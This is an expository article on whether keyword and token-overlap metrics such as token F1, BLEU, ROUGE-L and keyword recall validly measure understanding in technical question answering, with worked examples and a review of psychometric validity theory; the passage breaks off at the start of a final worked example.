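# Validity of keyword and token-overlap metrics for scoring technical question answering

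## What do keyword and token-overlap metrics compute?

Technical question answering means answering questions that require specialist knowledge, in fields such as medicine, law, engineering or computer support. The answerer may be a student or, in most recent research, a language model, which is a program that generates text. A common automatic way to grade a free-text answer is to compare it with a reference answer that the test makers wrote or selected in advance. Keyword and token-overlap metrics count how many words, or how many entries from a list of technical terms, the two answers share. The validity of such a score is the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation and use of it, such as treating it as a sign that the answerer understands the subject.

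Technical answers tend to be long. *The TechQA Dataset* (Chakravarti, Castelli and colleagues, 2019) pairs questions that users posted on IBM's support forums with passages from the company's technical notes. The answers in its training set average more than 48 words, compared with about 3 in SQuAD, a general-knowledge reading test. *Empower Large Language Model to Perform Better on Industrial Domain-Specific Question Answering* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) presents a similar collection of 32,000 questions from Microsoft's public forum, with answers averaging 382 tokens. In law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) uses several of the metrics below to score a range of models on 737 free-text questions, each with a reference answer written by an expert. A long answer can be worded correctly in many ways, but the reference gives only one.

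A small example makes the arithmetic visible. The question is "Why does salt melt the ice on a road?" and the reference answer is "Salt lowers the freezing point of water". Suppose four responses come in:

- the false answer: "Salt raises the freezing point of water";
- the brine answer, which is right: "Brine stays liquid at temperatures where pure water would freeze";
- the long answer, also right: "Salt lowers the freezing point of water, so the ice on the road melts even below zero degrees";
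- the word list: "salt water lowers of freezing point".

### Normalisation and exact match

A program has to cut both texts into tokens before it can count anything. The best-known rules for this come from SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset. To build it, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) paid online workers to write more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia passages and highlight the answer to each in the passage. They noted that these highlighted spans are easier to evaluate than free-form answers.

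The official scoring script, hosted on Hugging Face, converts each text to lower case and removes punctuation, the articles "a", "an" and "the", and extra spaces. The remaining words are the tokens. The salt reference has six tokens: salt, lowers, freezing, point, of, water.

These steps have some odd effects on technical text. The script deletes full stops without leaving a space, so "1.5 metres" becomes "15 metres". It treats the "A" in "vitamin A" as an article and removes it, leaving only "vitamin". It also deletes hyphens, so "freezing-point" becomes the single token "freezingpoint", which matches neither "freezing" nor "point". The script does not account for word endings or synonyms, so "freeze" and "freezing" are different tokens, as are "four" and "4".

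Other tests normalize answers differently. VisualQA's *Results Format Overview*, which sets the rules for a benchmark of questions about images, keeps decimal points, replaces most other punctuation with spaces, and converts number words to digits. Under those rules, 1.5 metres and 15 metres remain distinct, and "four" matches "4". Two published scores with the same name can therefore be computed from different tokens.

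Exact match, the strictest score, is 1 if the normalised response equals the normalised reference and 0 otherwise. The overall test score is the percentage of questions that score 1. All four responses to the salt question score 0, including the word list, which has the right tokens in the wrong order.

Even people who agree on an answer often don't choose exactly the same words. When Rajpurkar and colleagues scored one worker's answers against those of other workers, the exact-match rate was 77.0%. Most mismatches came from inessential words, as with "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough". The rate is lower for longer technical answers. For TechQA, two researchers separately marked the answers to the same 100 questions in the same documents, and they chose identical passages 61% of the time.

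The definition of "exact match" needs checking in each paper. *Fidelity Before Structure* (2026), a study of memory systems for language models, uses the term to mean that the normalised reference appears somewhere inside the normalised response. The long answer scores 1 under that definition.

### Token precision, recall and F1

Partial credit requires a count of shared tokens. The SQuAD script treats each text as a bag of tokens, which records how many times each token occurs but not the order. If a token occurs a different number of times in the two bags, the script counts the smaller number as shared. The response "salt, salt, salt" shares one token with the reference, because the reference contains "salt" once. *MedMemoryBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that keep track of a patient's history, uses the same counting method.

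Three scores follow from the count:

Token precision = shared tokens / response tokens

Token recall = shared tokens / reference tokens

Token F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Token F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, an average that lies closer to the smaller value. A response with perfect recall and a precision of 0.1 has an F1 of 0.18, whereas the ordinary average would be 0.55. If the texts share no tokens, the script returns 0.

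The formula has a simpler form. Write S for the number of shared tokens, A for the tokens in the response and R for those in the reference. Precision is then S/A and recall is S/R, so F1 is 2(S/A)(S/R) divided by (S/A + S/R). Multiplying top and bottom by AR/S leaves 2S/(A + R), or in words:

F1 = 2 × shared tokens / (response tokens + reference tokens)

*Connecting the Dots* (2026), a benchmark for memory in long conversations, gives the formula in both forms. The shorter form is easier to apply by hand.

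The false answer has six tokens and shares all but "raises" with the reference, so its F1 is 2 × 5 / (6 + 6) = 10/12, or 0.83. The brine answer has ten tokens, of which only "water" appears in the reference, so it scores 2 × 1 / (10 + 6) = 2/16, or 0.125. The long answer has fifteen tokens, including all six from the reference, and scores 2 × 6 / (15 + 6) = 12/21, or 0.57. The word list has the same six tokens as the reference and scores 12/12, or 1.0.

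| Response | Response tokens | Shared tokens | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False answer | 6 | 5 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Brine answer | 10 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.125 |
| Long answer | 15 | 6 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| Word list | 6 | 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If a response repeats the whole reference and adds other words until it is k times as long, its F1 is 2/(1 + k), whatever the added words are. That is 0.67 at twice the length and 0.5 at three times the length. *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (2023) gives an example. The question is where the band One Direction come from, and the reference is "London, England". The response "One Direction are from London, England" has six tokens, including both reference tokens, so its F1 is 0.5.

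If a response copies a reference of R tokens but replaces one of them with a word that isn't in the reference, its F1 is 1 − 1/R. For the six-token salt reference, this is 0.83, the score the false answer received. For a reference of 48 tokens, about the TechQA average, it is 0.98. The deduction depends only on the length of the reference, so it is the same whichever word is replaced.

F1 is also symmetrical, in that swapping the response and the reference exchanges precision and recall but leaves F1 the same. Precision and recall are easy to mix up. *PEDANTS* (Li, Mondal and colleagues, 2024) compares the reference "Jan 20, 2021" with the response "2021" and lists a precision of 0.33 and a recall of 1.0. F1 is 0.5 either way, but by the definitions above precision is 1.0, since the response's only token is in the reference, and recall is 0.33, since the response contains one of the reference's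 three tokens.

A test may have several reference answers for one question. The SQuAD script scores the response against each of them, keeps the highest score, and then averages over all the questions. If the salt question had a second reference, "Salt water freezes at a lower temperature than pure water", which has nine tokens, the brine answer would share "at", "pure" and one "water" with it. Its F1 would rise from 0.125 to 2 × 3 / (10 + 9), or 0.32. "Temperatures" and "freeze" would still not match, because the reference has "temperature" and "freezes". The false answer would keep its 0.83 from the original reference.

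Some researchers report token recall without precision. *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* proposes this for language models that reply in full sentences, since extra words cannot lower recall. The long answer and the word list then both score 1.0. The paper also describes a stricter version, which counts a response as correct only if it contains the entire reference as one unbroken string. Only the long answer passes that test.

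### Keyword recall

Token recall gives "of" the same weight as "freezing". Keyword recall avoids this by replacing the full reference with a prepared list of technical terms:

Keyword recall = listed terms found in the response / terms on the list

For the salt question, the keyword list might be "salt", "lowers" and "freezing point". The false answer contains "salt" and "freezing point" and scores 2/3, or 0.67. The brine answer contains none of the three and scores 0. The long answer and the word list contain all three and score 1.0.

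These scores depend on how the program matches terms. If it splits "freezing point" into two entries, the list grows from three to four and the false answer's score rises to 0.75. With the original list of three, a program that accepts only identical tokens will not find "lowers" in the correct response "Salt water has a lower freezing point", which scores 0.67, the same as the false answer. *MARK* (2025), a paper on giving language models a memory for specialist knowledge, allows a term to be matched by an identical string, by a search pattern that could cover "lower", "lowers" and "lowering", or by similarity of meaning as measured by another model.

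Some tests convert the ratio into a pass or a fail. *Fidelity Before Structure* calls the ratio "keyword coverage" and sets the pass mark at 0.80. A response can therefore miss two terms from a list of ten and still pass, but it must include all three terms from the salt list.

Metrics also differ in where the keyword list comes from. *Fidelity Before Structure* uses a curated list for each question. Yang and colleagues have a language model extract keywords and short phrases from the reference answer, then remove any that already appear in the question, so that a response gets no credit for repeating the question. They call the resulting metric the keyword/span hit rate. In the salt example, this removes "salt", which appears in the question, and leaves "lowers" and "freezing point". The false answer's score drops from 0.67 to 0.5, and the other three scores stay the same. *MARK* also uses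 a language model to extract the key points from the expected answer.

Keyword lists can also come from word counts. *A Keyword-Based Technique to Evaluate Broad Question Answer Script* (2025) describes a system for marking students' long written answers. The system counts how often each word occurs in source texts on the topic, then adds marks for source words the student uses and deducts marks for those the student omits. *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks* (2025) builds term lists for whole fields from collections of papers. Its method keeps hyphenated terms whole, joins words that regularly occur together into phrases of two to seven words, and merges two terms when their measured similarity exceeds 0.85. The list for one branch of physics includes "scale-free network" and "opinion dynamics". The paper uses its lists to write test questions and does not cover marking free-text answers,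 but the same procedure could produce a marking list.

Scoring against a list of facts differs from scoring against a list of terms, even where the formula looks the same, because a person or model must first judge whether the response states each fact. *MAM-AI* (2026), which describes a medical question-answering system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, reports "key-fact recall". A physician lists the key facts for each question, and the score is the share of them that the response conveys, with half credit for a partial mention. If the only fact listed were that salt lowers the freezing point of water, the false answer would score 0 despite using nearly all the same words.

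### BLEU and ROUGE-L

Bags of tokens ignore word order, but the metrics BLEU and ROUGE partly account for it. BLEU was introduced in 2002 for machine translation, and ROUGE in 2004 for automatic summarisation. *A Survey on Machine Reading Comprehension* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2020) attributes their later use in question answering to a similarity between the tasks. In each, a program generates text and the evaluator compares it with an existing correct version.

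BLEU uses n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens. For each n up to some maximum, it computes the share of the response's n-grams that also occur in the reference, again counting each one at most as often as the reference contains it. It then takes the geometric mean of these precisions. BLEU-1 uses only single tokens, and BLEU-2 adds pairs. If no pair matches, BLEU-2 is 0.

Precision alone would favour very short responses, so BLEU includes a brevity penalty. For a response of c tokens and a reference of r tokens, the penalty multiplies the score by 1 when c is at least r, and by e^(1 − r/c) when c is smaller. The fragment "freezing point of water" has a precision of 1.0, but it has four tokens and the reference has six, so the multiplier is e^(−0.5) and its BLEU-1 is 0.61. BLEU has no separate penalty for long responses because surplus words already reduce precision.

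With the normalised tokens from before, the false answer matches five of six single tokens and three of five pairs. Its BLEU-2 is the square root of 5/6 × 3/5, which is 0.71. The word list matches every token but only one pair, "freezing point", and gets the square root of 1 × 1/5, or 0.45. (BLEU programs normally keep the articles, which would shift these figures a little.)

ROUGE is a family of measures that Lin introduced in *ROUGE*. ROUGE-N is n-gram recall, the share of the reference's n-grams that occur in the candidate summary. ROUGE-L instead uses the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of tokens that appears in both texts in the same order, with or without other tokens in between. Dividing its length by the number of tokens in the reference gives recall, and dividing it by the number in the candidate summary gives precision. The two are combined using a weight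 β, and β = 1 gives an ordinary F1. The summarisation contests Lin was writing for set β so high that only recall mattered.

Lin illustrated the difference between ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L with the reference "police killed the gunman". The candidates "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" each share one pair of adjacent words with it, "the gunman", so ROUGE-2 gives them the same score. ROUGE-L gives the first 0.75, because it has three of the reference's four words in order ("police", "the" and "gunman"), and the second 0.5, because it has only "the gunman" in order.

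For the salt question, the false answer keeps five reference tokens in order, so its ROUGE-L at β = 1 is 5/6, the same as its token F1. The word list scores lower, at 0.67, because its longest sequence in the reference's order is "salt, lowers, freezing, point", which is four tokens of six.

| Response | Keyword recall | BLEU-2 | ROUGE-L (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answer | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
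| Brine answer | 0 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Long answer | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| Word list | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

### Embedding similarity

Every score so far is an overlap metric, which counts the words or phrases that two texts share. Embedding similarity works differently, though papers often report it in the same table. An embedding is a list of numbers that a trained model assigns to a word or text, so that items with related meanings get similar lists. Oliva, Correia and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric*, put such measures in a separate group, between word matching and grading by a language model. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as arrows in space. It is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

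The simplest embedding metric gives each whole answer one embedding and takes the cosine similarity between the response's embedding and the reference's. BERTScore, introduced in 2020 and tested on tasks including translation and image captioning, instead gives each token an embedding that depends on the sentence around it, then pairs the token with the most similar one in the other text. Precision is the average similarity over the response's tokens, recall is the average over the reference's tokens, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. "Freeze" in the brine answer can therefore earn credit for being close to "freezing".

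These measures use different scales from the overlap metrics and from one another. Yang and colleagues had GPT-4 answer their Microsoft questions with help from a smaller model trained on the company's documentation. The same answers averaged 71.2% by whole-answer embedding similarity, 56.9% by BERTScore and 33.1% by keyword hit rate.

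## Why are technical answers still scored this way?

Language models can now grade free-text answers, but researchers in specialist fields still count shared words, partly because the counts take little compute, are repeatable and are easy to check. Some also argue that technical vocabulary makes word counts more trustworthy in these fields than elsewhere.

### How common the practice is

Li and colleagues, who built the PEDANTS grading program, reviewed which scores researchers used when training question-answering models between 2022 and 2024. Of the eleven papers in their table, ten used exact match or token F1 and one used GPT-4 as the grader. (The text of the paper's later version says twelve of fourteen.) Most of those papers tested general knowledge with short answers.

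Overlap metrics are also common in medicine, where answers are longer. In *Natural Language Generation in Healthcare*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2025) reviewed 113 studies from 2018 to 2024 in which programs wrote medical text, including summaries and reports as well as answers. ROUGE was used in 74 of the studies and BLEU in 60, while 36 had people rate the text on a scale. The reviewers acknowledge that ROUGE and BLEU miss different wordings of the same meaning, and say the metrics are popular because they are easy to calculate.

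More recent papers do the same. *ECG-Expert-QA* (2025) scores answers about heart disease with BLEU-1 and ROUGE-L. *ProMed* (2025) uses BLEU-4 and a recall form of ROUGE for open-ended clinical questions. *Retrieval as Generation* (2026) averages ROUGE and token F1 on a biomedical test and treats the highest average as a sign of more accurate answers.

Other researchers report overlap scores alongside a second kind of grade. For *EchoQA* (2025), a set of questions about heart ultrasound reports, clinicians also checked the responses by hand. *EngIntervene* (2026), a test of engineering design, grades free-text answers against separate criteria taken from the reference instead of using word matching.

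CRISS, a chatbot for cancer registrars, is a fuller example. Registrars turn medical records into the standard codes behind cancer statistics. In *CRISS*, Seth, Beheshti and colleagues (2026) tested 22 model configurations on 208 questions and reported ROUGE, token recall (which they call containment), two embedding measures and the grades of two language-model judges. They describe automatic metrics as "scalable, reproducible, and judge-free", and suggest them as a first check on a service that may handle hundreds of questions a day.

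### The practical case

In Li and colleagues' tests, token F1 scored 10,000 answers in three seconds on an ordinary processor, at no charge. GPT-4 took 140 minutes and cost about $120. Prometheus 2, a freely available model trained to grade, took almost 19 hours on one graphics processor. These differences add up when developers grade repeatedly during training. Checking three candidate models after each of three passes through the data requires nine rounds of grading. Nine rounds would take 21 hours and cost about $1,080 with GPT-4, compared with 27 seconds and no charge with token F1.

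Keyword and token-overlap metrics save little money over model judges in a one-off test. Kumar, Motiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Enginuity*, tested four models on diagrams from military repair manuals and paid about $174 to use the two commercial ones. Having language models judge roughly 480 free-text answers added less than 5% to that, or under $9. Cost is a better argument against human graders. Seth and colleagues had about 4,600 responses, too many for experts to review, and the Colombian law benchmark has the same problem. But Seth and colleagues ran both of their judge models over the whole set.

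Repeatability is harder for a model judge to match. A word-overlap script gives a pair of texts the same score on any machine and in any year. Li and colleagues point out that GPT-4's output changes with updates and that fifteen countries had banned access to it as of 2024. A hosted judge may also refuse to grade an answer on a sensitive subject, a problem word counts don't have. Researchers can avoid some of this by downloading a judge model and keeping a fixed copy, but they need the hardware to run it.

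Overlap scores are also easy to check, since anyone who doubts a token F1 of 0.57 can list the matching words and recalculate it. The CRISS judges were harder to check. Both judges flagged 70% of one group's answers to hard questions for citing rules that did not exist or did not apply. When the researchers read flagged answers themselves, they found some with no invented citations.

Finally, old metrics let researchers compare new results with earlier ones. *BOS Summary* (2026), for example, still applies SQuAD-style normalisation and token F1 to QuAC, an established test of conversational question answering. The comparison is valid only if everyone uses the same scoring script. In Kumar and colleagues' study, models wrote "self-locking nut" where the manual's parts list has "NUT, SELF-LOCKING, HE". Under the SQuAD rules, the two share two tokens and the F1 is 0.8. Kumar and colleagues describe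 splitting text at spaces and leaving punctuation in place. Under that rule the F1 is 0, because the commas in the parts list stop both "nut" and "self-locking" from matching. They attribute their low F1 scores to paraphrase, but punctuation may account for some of the loss.

Overlap metrics also had a statistical advantage in their study. With only 60 questions, the judges' scores were too uncertain to rank the models, but token F1 was precise enough to put GPT-5.2 Chat (0.298) clearly ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 (0.221) when both reasoned step by step. However, Claude had the higher average score from the judges, 3.20 to 3.00 out of 5. Kumar and colleagues attribute the disagreement to GPT's shorter, more literal answers, so token F1 may have been a precise measure of style.

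### The argument from technical vocabulary

None of these advantages bears on whether the score is right. For that, technical fields have an argument of their own:

1. Technical terms have few synonyms.
2. People who know a subject use its terms.
3. So the presence of the terms in an answer is evidence that the answerer knows the subject.

In *Automatic Short Answer Grading and Feedback Using Text Mining Methods*, Süzen, Gorban and colleagues (2018) assume that students who lack knowledge of a topic will be unable to produce all the words of the model answer, or synonyms for them.

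**Some technical terms have few synonyms.** One question in their material asks which operation on a stack, a way of storing data, corresponds to "enqueue" on a queue. The answer is "push", and a student who knows it has little reason to write anything else. But most words in a longer technical answer are ordinary. Another model answer in the set is "To simulate the behaviour of portions of the desired software product", and students wrote "part" for "portion" and "final" for "desired". A keyword list avoids this problem by leaving out the ordinary words.

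Technical fields have abbreviations, codes, units and formulas that stand for the same things, even if their prose has few synonyms. Seth and colleagues give the example of "Bladder NOS" (not otherwise specified) and "C67.9", which identify the same tumour site but share no token. The table applies the SQuAD rules to this pair and some others.

| Reference | Response | Same meaning? | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
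| Bladder NOS | C67.9 | Yes | 0 |
| random access memory | RAM | Yes | 0 |
| sodium chloride | NaCl | Yes | 0 |
| 150 cm | 1.5 m | Yes | 0 |
| 3 MW | 3 mW | No | 1.0 |
| pH > 7 | pH < 7 | No | 1.0 |
| -5 °C | 5 °C | No | 1.0 |

The last three rows are more worrying. Lower-casing makes "MW" (megawatts) and "mW" (milliwatts) identical, although they differ by a factor of a billion. The script also deletes ">", "<" and the hyphen used as a minus sign because it treats them as punctuation. As a result, each of these wrong answers also passes exact match. A longer list of accepted terms would fix the first four rows, but the last three need a different normalisation.

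**Experts usually use the terms when they commit to an answer.** But sometimes the expert response is to hold back, because the record doesn't contain enough to settle the matter. In the CRISS tests, commercial models working from the registry manuals hedged or declined in 23.1% of responses and had a token recall of 0.288. Locally run models with the same manuals did so in 15.3% of responses and had a recall of 0.401. Seth and colleagues caution that the local models' higher scores may partly reflect a readiness to commit rather than better reasoning. Hedging can't fully explain the differences in recall, though, because models without the manuals hedged or declined about as rarely as the local ones (15.2%) and had the lowest recall, 0.225.

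**Terms are evidence of knowledge.** Even if every expert uses the listed terms, how strongly they indicate knowledge depends on how often everyone else uses them. Suppose that half of the answerers understand a point and 90% of those use the terms. If only 10% of the others use them, the probability that an answer containing the terms comes from someone who understands the point is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05), or 90%. If 80% of the others use them, the probability is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.40), or 53%, only slightly above the 50% for all answerers.

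The low figure for the others is plausible among students who write what they believe and who picked up the vocabulary while learning the subject. Among such students, those who use more of the terms probably know more on average. This does not show that any one answer reflects understanding, because a student can remember a phrase without understanding it, and a student who expects to be scored by a count of terms can add them on purpose.

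The claim about groups is weaker for language models, which learn from text and can produce a field's vocabulary even when their answers are wrong. CRISS also gives its models passages from the coding manuals before they answer, so they already have the right terms. Seth and colleagues warn that a model may find the appropriate terminology and still misapply the rule. Their averages are consistent with this. ROUGE-1 rose from 0.096 on easy questions to 0.179 on hard ones, while the best score from the judges fell from 4.39 to 2.94 out of 5. Length may account for some of the rise in ROUGE-1. The hard questions tend to have several parts, so their reference answers are probably longer, and a long response loses less precision against a long reference.

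### When teachers' marks follow the words

The best evidence for the vocabulary argument comes from human marking. Süzen and colleagues took 29 students' answers to the question "What is the role of a prototype program in problem solving?", from an introductory computer science class at the University of North Texas. Two teachers had marked each answer from 0 to 5. The model answer was the sentence about simulating portions of the desired software product. The researchers removed common words such as "the" from it and reduced the rest to their stems, which left six: simulate, behaviour, portion, desire, software and product. They counted how many of the six were missing from each student's answer.

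The correlation between the number of missing words and the marks was −0.81 for one teacher and −0.83 for the other. The two teachers' marks correlated at 0.82, so the number of missing words predicted each teacher's marks about as well as the other teacher's marks did. Grouping the published marks by the number of model words used gives the following averages.

| Model words used | Share of the six | Students | Average mark out of 5 |
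|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.00 | 9 | 4.89 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 1 | 5.00 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 3 | 4.67 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 4 | 3.13 |
| 0 | 0 | 12 | 2.25 |

Marks fall as answers use fewer of the model words, but not in proportion. Three students used only a third of the model words and still averaged 4.67, whereas marks proportional to the share of words used would have averaged 1.67. To turn word counts into marks, the researchers fitted a curve with three adjustable parameters. Measured against the average of the two teachers' marks, the curve's mean squared error was 0.17, compared with 0.25 for the teachers. This comparison favours the curve because the researchers fitted it to those same averages and did not test it on new answers.

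They repeated the exercise on three more questions. For one about how a compiler handles inline functions, the curve's error was 0.38, close to the teachers' 0.36. For one about passing arrays to functions, answers with the same number of model words could get anything from 1 to 5. For the last, about which stages of software development the testing stage influences, the marks showed no trend, and the curve's error was 1.13 against the teachers' 0.43. One student wrote "Coding and refining", which has two of the eight model words, and got full marks from both teachers. Another listed nine stages of development, including coding, testing and refining. That answer has three of the eight words, and the teachers gave it 4 and 1.

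The count can therefore predict marks on some questions, but whether this supports the metric depends on why the teachers' marks followed the words. As the vocabulary argument suggests, the students who understood prototypes may have used the right terms, and the teachers may have rewarded the understanding. Süzen and colleagues suggest instead that people marking large numbers of answers may drift into spotting key words rather than "reading for meaning". In that case, the program and the teachers agree because they share a fault, and the high correlation is evidence against the marking.

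A third possible explanation is that some students were reciting from memory. Nine of the 29 students used all six words, including "portion" and "desire", which are not technical terms and which few people would choose independently. One wrote "it simulates the behavior of portions of the desired software product", which is almost the model answer word for word. The students most likely got this wording from a shared textbook or lecture. The teachers could hardly refuse marks to a correct sentence, but in these cases the word count probably measured memory of that sentence. Another student wrote that a prototype helps to establish whether a program is feasible, which is a real use of prototypes, but matched one word and received marks of 4 and 3.

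Marks alone can't separate these explanations without new grades from people who judged each answer's correctness without seeing the model answer, and the study has none. Süzen and colleagues acknowledge that their system copies human scoring and "knows nothing about correct scoring".

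## What would make such a score a valid measure of understanding?

Süzen and colleagues found that word counts agreed with teachers' marks, but this agreement does not show what either one measures. Psychologists faced the same problem when they began to test qualities that nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety and intelligence. From the 1950s on, they worked out what evidence a tester needs before treating a score as a measure of such a quality.

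### Constructs that no single observation defines

Some tests only have to predict something observable, which psychologists call the criterion. An employer who picks workers with a block-handling test can compare their scores with their later output, and need not care what else the test measures. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, dealt with the harder case, in which no available criterion fully captures the quality of interest. They called such a quality a construct, a "postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance".

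Understanding of a mechanism is a construct in this sense. Someone who understands how a refrigerator works can usually explain it, predict what will happen if a part fails, and notice a mistake in another person's explanation. These are all signs of understanding, but each can mislead. Someone may give a good explanation from memory without understanding the machine, or understand it but explain it badly because they write poorly.

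An expert's mark, like a word-overlap score, is only a sign of understanding. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a tester who uses a psychiatrist's ratings to check whether patients who count the dots in a drawing are "compulsively rigid". When asked why an easy-going patient got a high rating, the psychiatrist recalls that the patient straightened a crooked desk blotter. Counting dots may be as good a sign of rigidity as that. If the test and the ratings agree, the tester can conclude that they share a factor, but not yet what it is. Likewise, the agreement between Süzen and colleagues' word counts and the teachers' marks is evidence that the two share a factor, but doesn't establish that the factor is understanding.

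Cronbach and Meehl identify the factor behind the scores by looking at how the scores relate to many other things. They hold that a construct gets its meaning from a "nomological network", a system of laws that connect it to other constructs and to observations. In their example, a supposed test of anxiety correlates at 0.45 with ratings of tenseness and at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale. It barely correlates with social class or career aims, so it is fairly safe to reject the idea that the test measures academic ambition.

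If a keyword score measures understanding, scores should rise after good teaching, high scorers should do better on unfamiliar problems, and rewording an answer without changing its meaning should not change the score. Token F1's formula is enough to show that it fails the last test, since replacing "lowers" with "reduces" cuts the score as much as replacing it with "raises". Cronbach and Meehl accept this kind of evidence. They cite empathy tests that scored people on how well they predicted someone else's questionnaire answers. A mathematical argument showed that the scores depended partly on how the test-takers saw people in general, so testers could not treat them as a measure of skill at understanding a particular person.

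A new measure can become more trusted than the criterion first used to validate it. People first trusted thermometers because the readings agreed with their sense of touch, and now they trust a thermometer over their hand. Besides giving consistent readings, thermometers showed other regularities more precisely, such as the melting points of materials, and physicists eventually explained why heat expands mercury. A word count would need comparable support before anyone preferred it to a careful expert.

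### One judgement, two threats

By the 1990s it was common to divide validity into content, criterion and construct validity. Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, argued that validity is a single question of how far evidence and theory support the conclusions people draw from a score and the ways they use it. On this view, validity is a property of a score's interpretation. Token F1 is a good measure of shared wording, but interpreting it as a measure of understanding requires separate evidence.

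Messick named two threats to interpreting a score as a measure of a construct such as understanding. The first, construct underrepresentation, occurs when a test leaves out important parts of the construct. For example, a list of a refrigerator's five main parts omits the order in which the refrigerant passes through them and the direction of heat flow, which make up most of the explanation. The second, construct-irrelevant variance, occurs when scores differ for reasons outside the construct, such as an answer's length or the writer's choice of synonyms.

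Irrelevant variance can raise or lower a score. Messick calls it construct-irrelevant difficulty when it makes a test too hard for some people, as when a science exam requires so much reading that weak readers fail it. Construct-irrelevant easiness makes a test too easy for some people, as when they already know the passage in a reading test. The correct answer about brine and road salt is an example of irrelevant difficulty, since it matched only one word of its reference. A student who has memorised the model answer benefits from irrelevant easiness. If a class contains both kinds of student, the errors may cancel in the average, so the class result looks reasonable while individual grades are wrong.

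What counts as irrelevant depends on the construct, and Messick admits that this can be contentious. Skill in communicating mathematical ideas is arguably irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but American mathematics teachers' standards include it in a broader quality called "mathematical power". Technical vocabulary raises the same issue. A cancer registrar has to record a tumour under the exact standard code, so a paraphrase is a failure. A keyword count may suit the construct fairly well if it is command of the official terms, but the wording should matter much less if it is understanding why a tumour gets that code.

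### Does understanding have to exist?

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, reject much of this theory. They define a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. Borsboom's doctoral thesis, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, makes the case at greater length. It argues that "Test X measures the attitude towards nuclear energy" and "Attitudes do not exist" cannot both be true, but that a theory that defines constructs only by their place in a network allows both.

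The thesis also argues that psychology has no networks tight enough to single out one attribute. Many things besides intelligence might rise with general knowledge and fall with criminal behaviour. Borsboom also points out that a well-known intelligence test comes in a heavy box that would be very useful for hitting people, so usefulness is not enough to make a test valid.

The dispute matters for keyword scores in three ways. One is whether the attribute exists. Cronbach and Meehl's approach lets a tester use "understanding" for a pattern of performances that tend to go together. Borsboom and colleagues' definition requires the tester to claim that something in the answerer produces those performances. That claim is easier to defend for a narrow attribute, such as knowing that refrigerant absorbs heat as it evaporates, than for "technical understanding" in general. It is harder still to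 defend for a language model, whose performances may not go together in the way a person's do.

The causal part of the definition matters most in practice, because a correlation with teachers' marks does not distinguish understanding from memory. Borsboom and colleagues want validation research to examine how the attribute affects the score. A researcher could teach two groups the same mechanism in different words, then compare their keyword scores and success on new problems. If both groups solve the problems equally well but the group taught in the reference's wording gets higher keyword scores, exposure to that wording caused the difference.

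They also disagree about whether validity comes in degrees. Messick, like Cronbach and Meehl, holds that it does. In Borsboom's thesis, a test either measures the attribute or does not, and how well it does so is a separate question. This definition is more lenient than it first appears, because a keyword score affected slightly by understanding and heavily by length would count as valid, even though it would be a poor basis for grading. Treating validity as a matter of degree is more helpful for deciding whether to use a score.

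In *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, Cizek argues that the term "validity" covers two incompatible concerns, support for what a score means and support for using it. This distinction suits some uses of overlap metrics. For example, a developer may accept that token F1 does not measure understanding and still use it to catch a software update that has made a model produce gibberish.

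In *Primacy of theory*, Ramminger and Jacobs (2024) compared Cronbach and Meehl's position with that of Borsboom and colleagues and found that both make sound measurement depend on psychological theory. On either view, then, a test maker needs to work out what understanding the mechanism involves, and how it would show in an answer, before choosing the keywords.

### Reliability is not validity

Reliability means consistency, and a word counter is reliable in one sense because it gives the same text the same score every time. A program that counted commas would be just as consistent, so this repeatability does not show that the score measures understanding.

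Scores can also be consistent from one set of questions to the next, and this consistency is easier to mistake for validity. Suppose a person's average score is the sum of three independent parts: understanding, writing style and luck with the particular questions. Across a group, understanding contributes a variance (a measure of spread) of 2, style 6 and luck 2, for a total of 10. Each person's understanding and style stay the same from test to test, so the reliability is 8/10, or a respectable 0.80. But understanding accounts for only 2 of the 10 units of variance, so the correlation between score and understanding is √(2/10), or 0.45.

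Lengthening the test hardly improves the score's correlation with understanding. With four times as many questions, the variance due to luck falls to 0.5 and the reliability rises to 8/8.5, or 0.94, but the correlation rises only from 0.45 to 0.49. Even an infinitely long test would raise it only to 0.50.

This is why Messick's definition of irrelevant variance refers to "excess reliable variance." Cronbach and Meehl add that high internal consistency, or close agreement among a test's questions, may even lower validity. Test makers often remove questions that fit poorly with the rest. If scores depend mostly on style, this may remove the questions on which style helps least.

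### From a word count to a decision

Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, gives a procedure for meeting the general demand for evidence. As *Validity arguments for patient-reported outcomes* describes it, the tester writes down the intended interpretation and use of the score, including every inference between the score and the decision, then evaluates the evidence for each. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments* (2015), a guide for medical educators, lists scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and implications as the four inferences. It advises collecting evidence on all of them but concentrating on the most questionable assumptions.

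Suppose a college gives trainee technicians 20 written questions about refrigeration. A program computes keyword recall for each answer, and the college lets every trainee who averages at least 0.80 repair refrigerators unsupervised.

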